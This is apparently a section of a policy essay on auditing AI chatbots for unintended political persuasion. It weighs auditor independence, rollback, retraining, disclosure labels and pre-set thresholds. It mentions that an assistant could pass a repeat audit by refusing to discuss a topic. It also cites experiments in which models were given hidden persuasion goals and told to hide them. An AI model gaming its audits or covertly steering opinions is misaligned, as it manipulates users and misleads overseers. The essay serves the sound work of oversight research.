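Google DeepMind's experiment shows that a provider can test persuasion on thousands of people and publish the results, some of which appeared in Gemini 3 Pro's model card. But both versions of the model had a hidden goal, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of default answers. Google could measure it by adding a group that talks to a version of the model without a hidden goal. A group the same size as the others would require about 3,400 more people.

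Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, and that no single institution should control AI oversight. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from more auditing, but their argument against control by a single institution is especially strong when audits concern shifts in political opinion.

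Private auditors have a different problem, because the companies they audit also pay them. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed that auditors who depend on a few large clients can fail to report serious problems. Paying the same fee whatever the result helps, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of getting next year's contract. Providers could instead pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign the auditors.

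University researchers and an auditor could also divide the work. The researchers can measure an opinion shift with only participants and the public product, so they don't need confidential information. The auditor, who has access to private records, can then investigate what caused the shift and who knew about it. A provider would find it harder to influence both than to influence a single auditor.

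### After an audit finds a shift

If the shift began with a particular update, the provider can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A rollback is quick, but it won't remove a lean that every earlier version had.

Retraining can reduce a lasting lean, as it did in the small model that Phan and colleagues trained, but the provider has to repeat the outcome audit afterwards to find out whether people's opinions still shift. The repeat audit should include some issues that weren't used in the retraining, because the model may have improved only on the ones that were. It should also measure what people learned, since an assistant could pass by refusing to discuss strikes.

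The provider could instead tell users about the shift. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested disclosure on 1,500 British adults, using a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale, and those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated moved 13.1. The label had little effect on persuasion, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know this.

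A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. They moved only 6.3 points, argued back more, and thought worse of the campaign.

This remedy works poorly for unintended persuasion, because there is no campaign or secret instruction to reveal. A company honestly describing its intent would say that nobody told the assistant to favour strikers. That would probably reassure readers and might make them less careful.

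A provider could disclose the measured effect instead. It might tell users that, in tests, people who read the assistant's summaries of labour disputes became slightly more sympathetic to strikers than people who read Wikipedia. Such a notice might work even if it were vague. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which warnings cut persuasion by about 48%. A general warning that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade, and may present one side of an issue, worked about as well as one that also named the chatbot's position. Neither warning significantly reduced people's trust in AI overall.

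But those chatbots were also trying to persuade, and they argued against the participant's view whenever the participant had a clear one. People who have been warned can recognise and resist an argument against their own position. They have much less to resist in an accurate summary that gives the strikers a little more space, and warnings failed to protect people from a slanted writing assistant. Even if a notice halved a shift of 0.14, the provider would need about 3,200 people with the notice and another 3,200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

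Before it runs the audit, a provider should decide how large a shift will lead to a rollback, retraining or a notice. If it waits until it has seen the result, it will be tempted to set the limit just above the shift it measured. It should also decide in advance what would justify leaving a shift alone, such as evidence that people ended up better informed, and publish that justification with the result.
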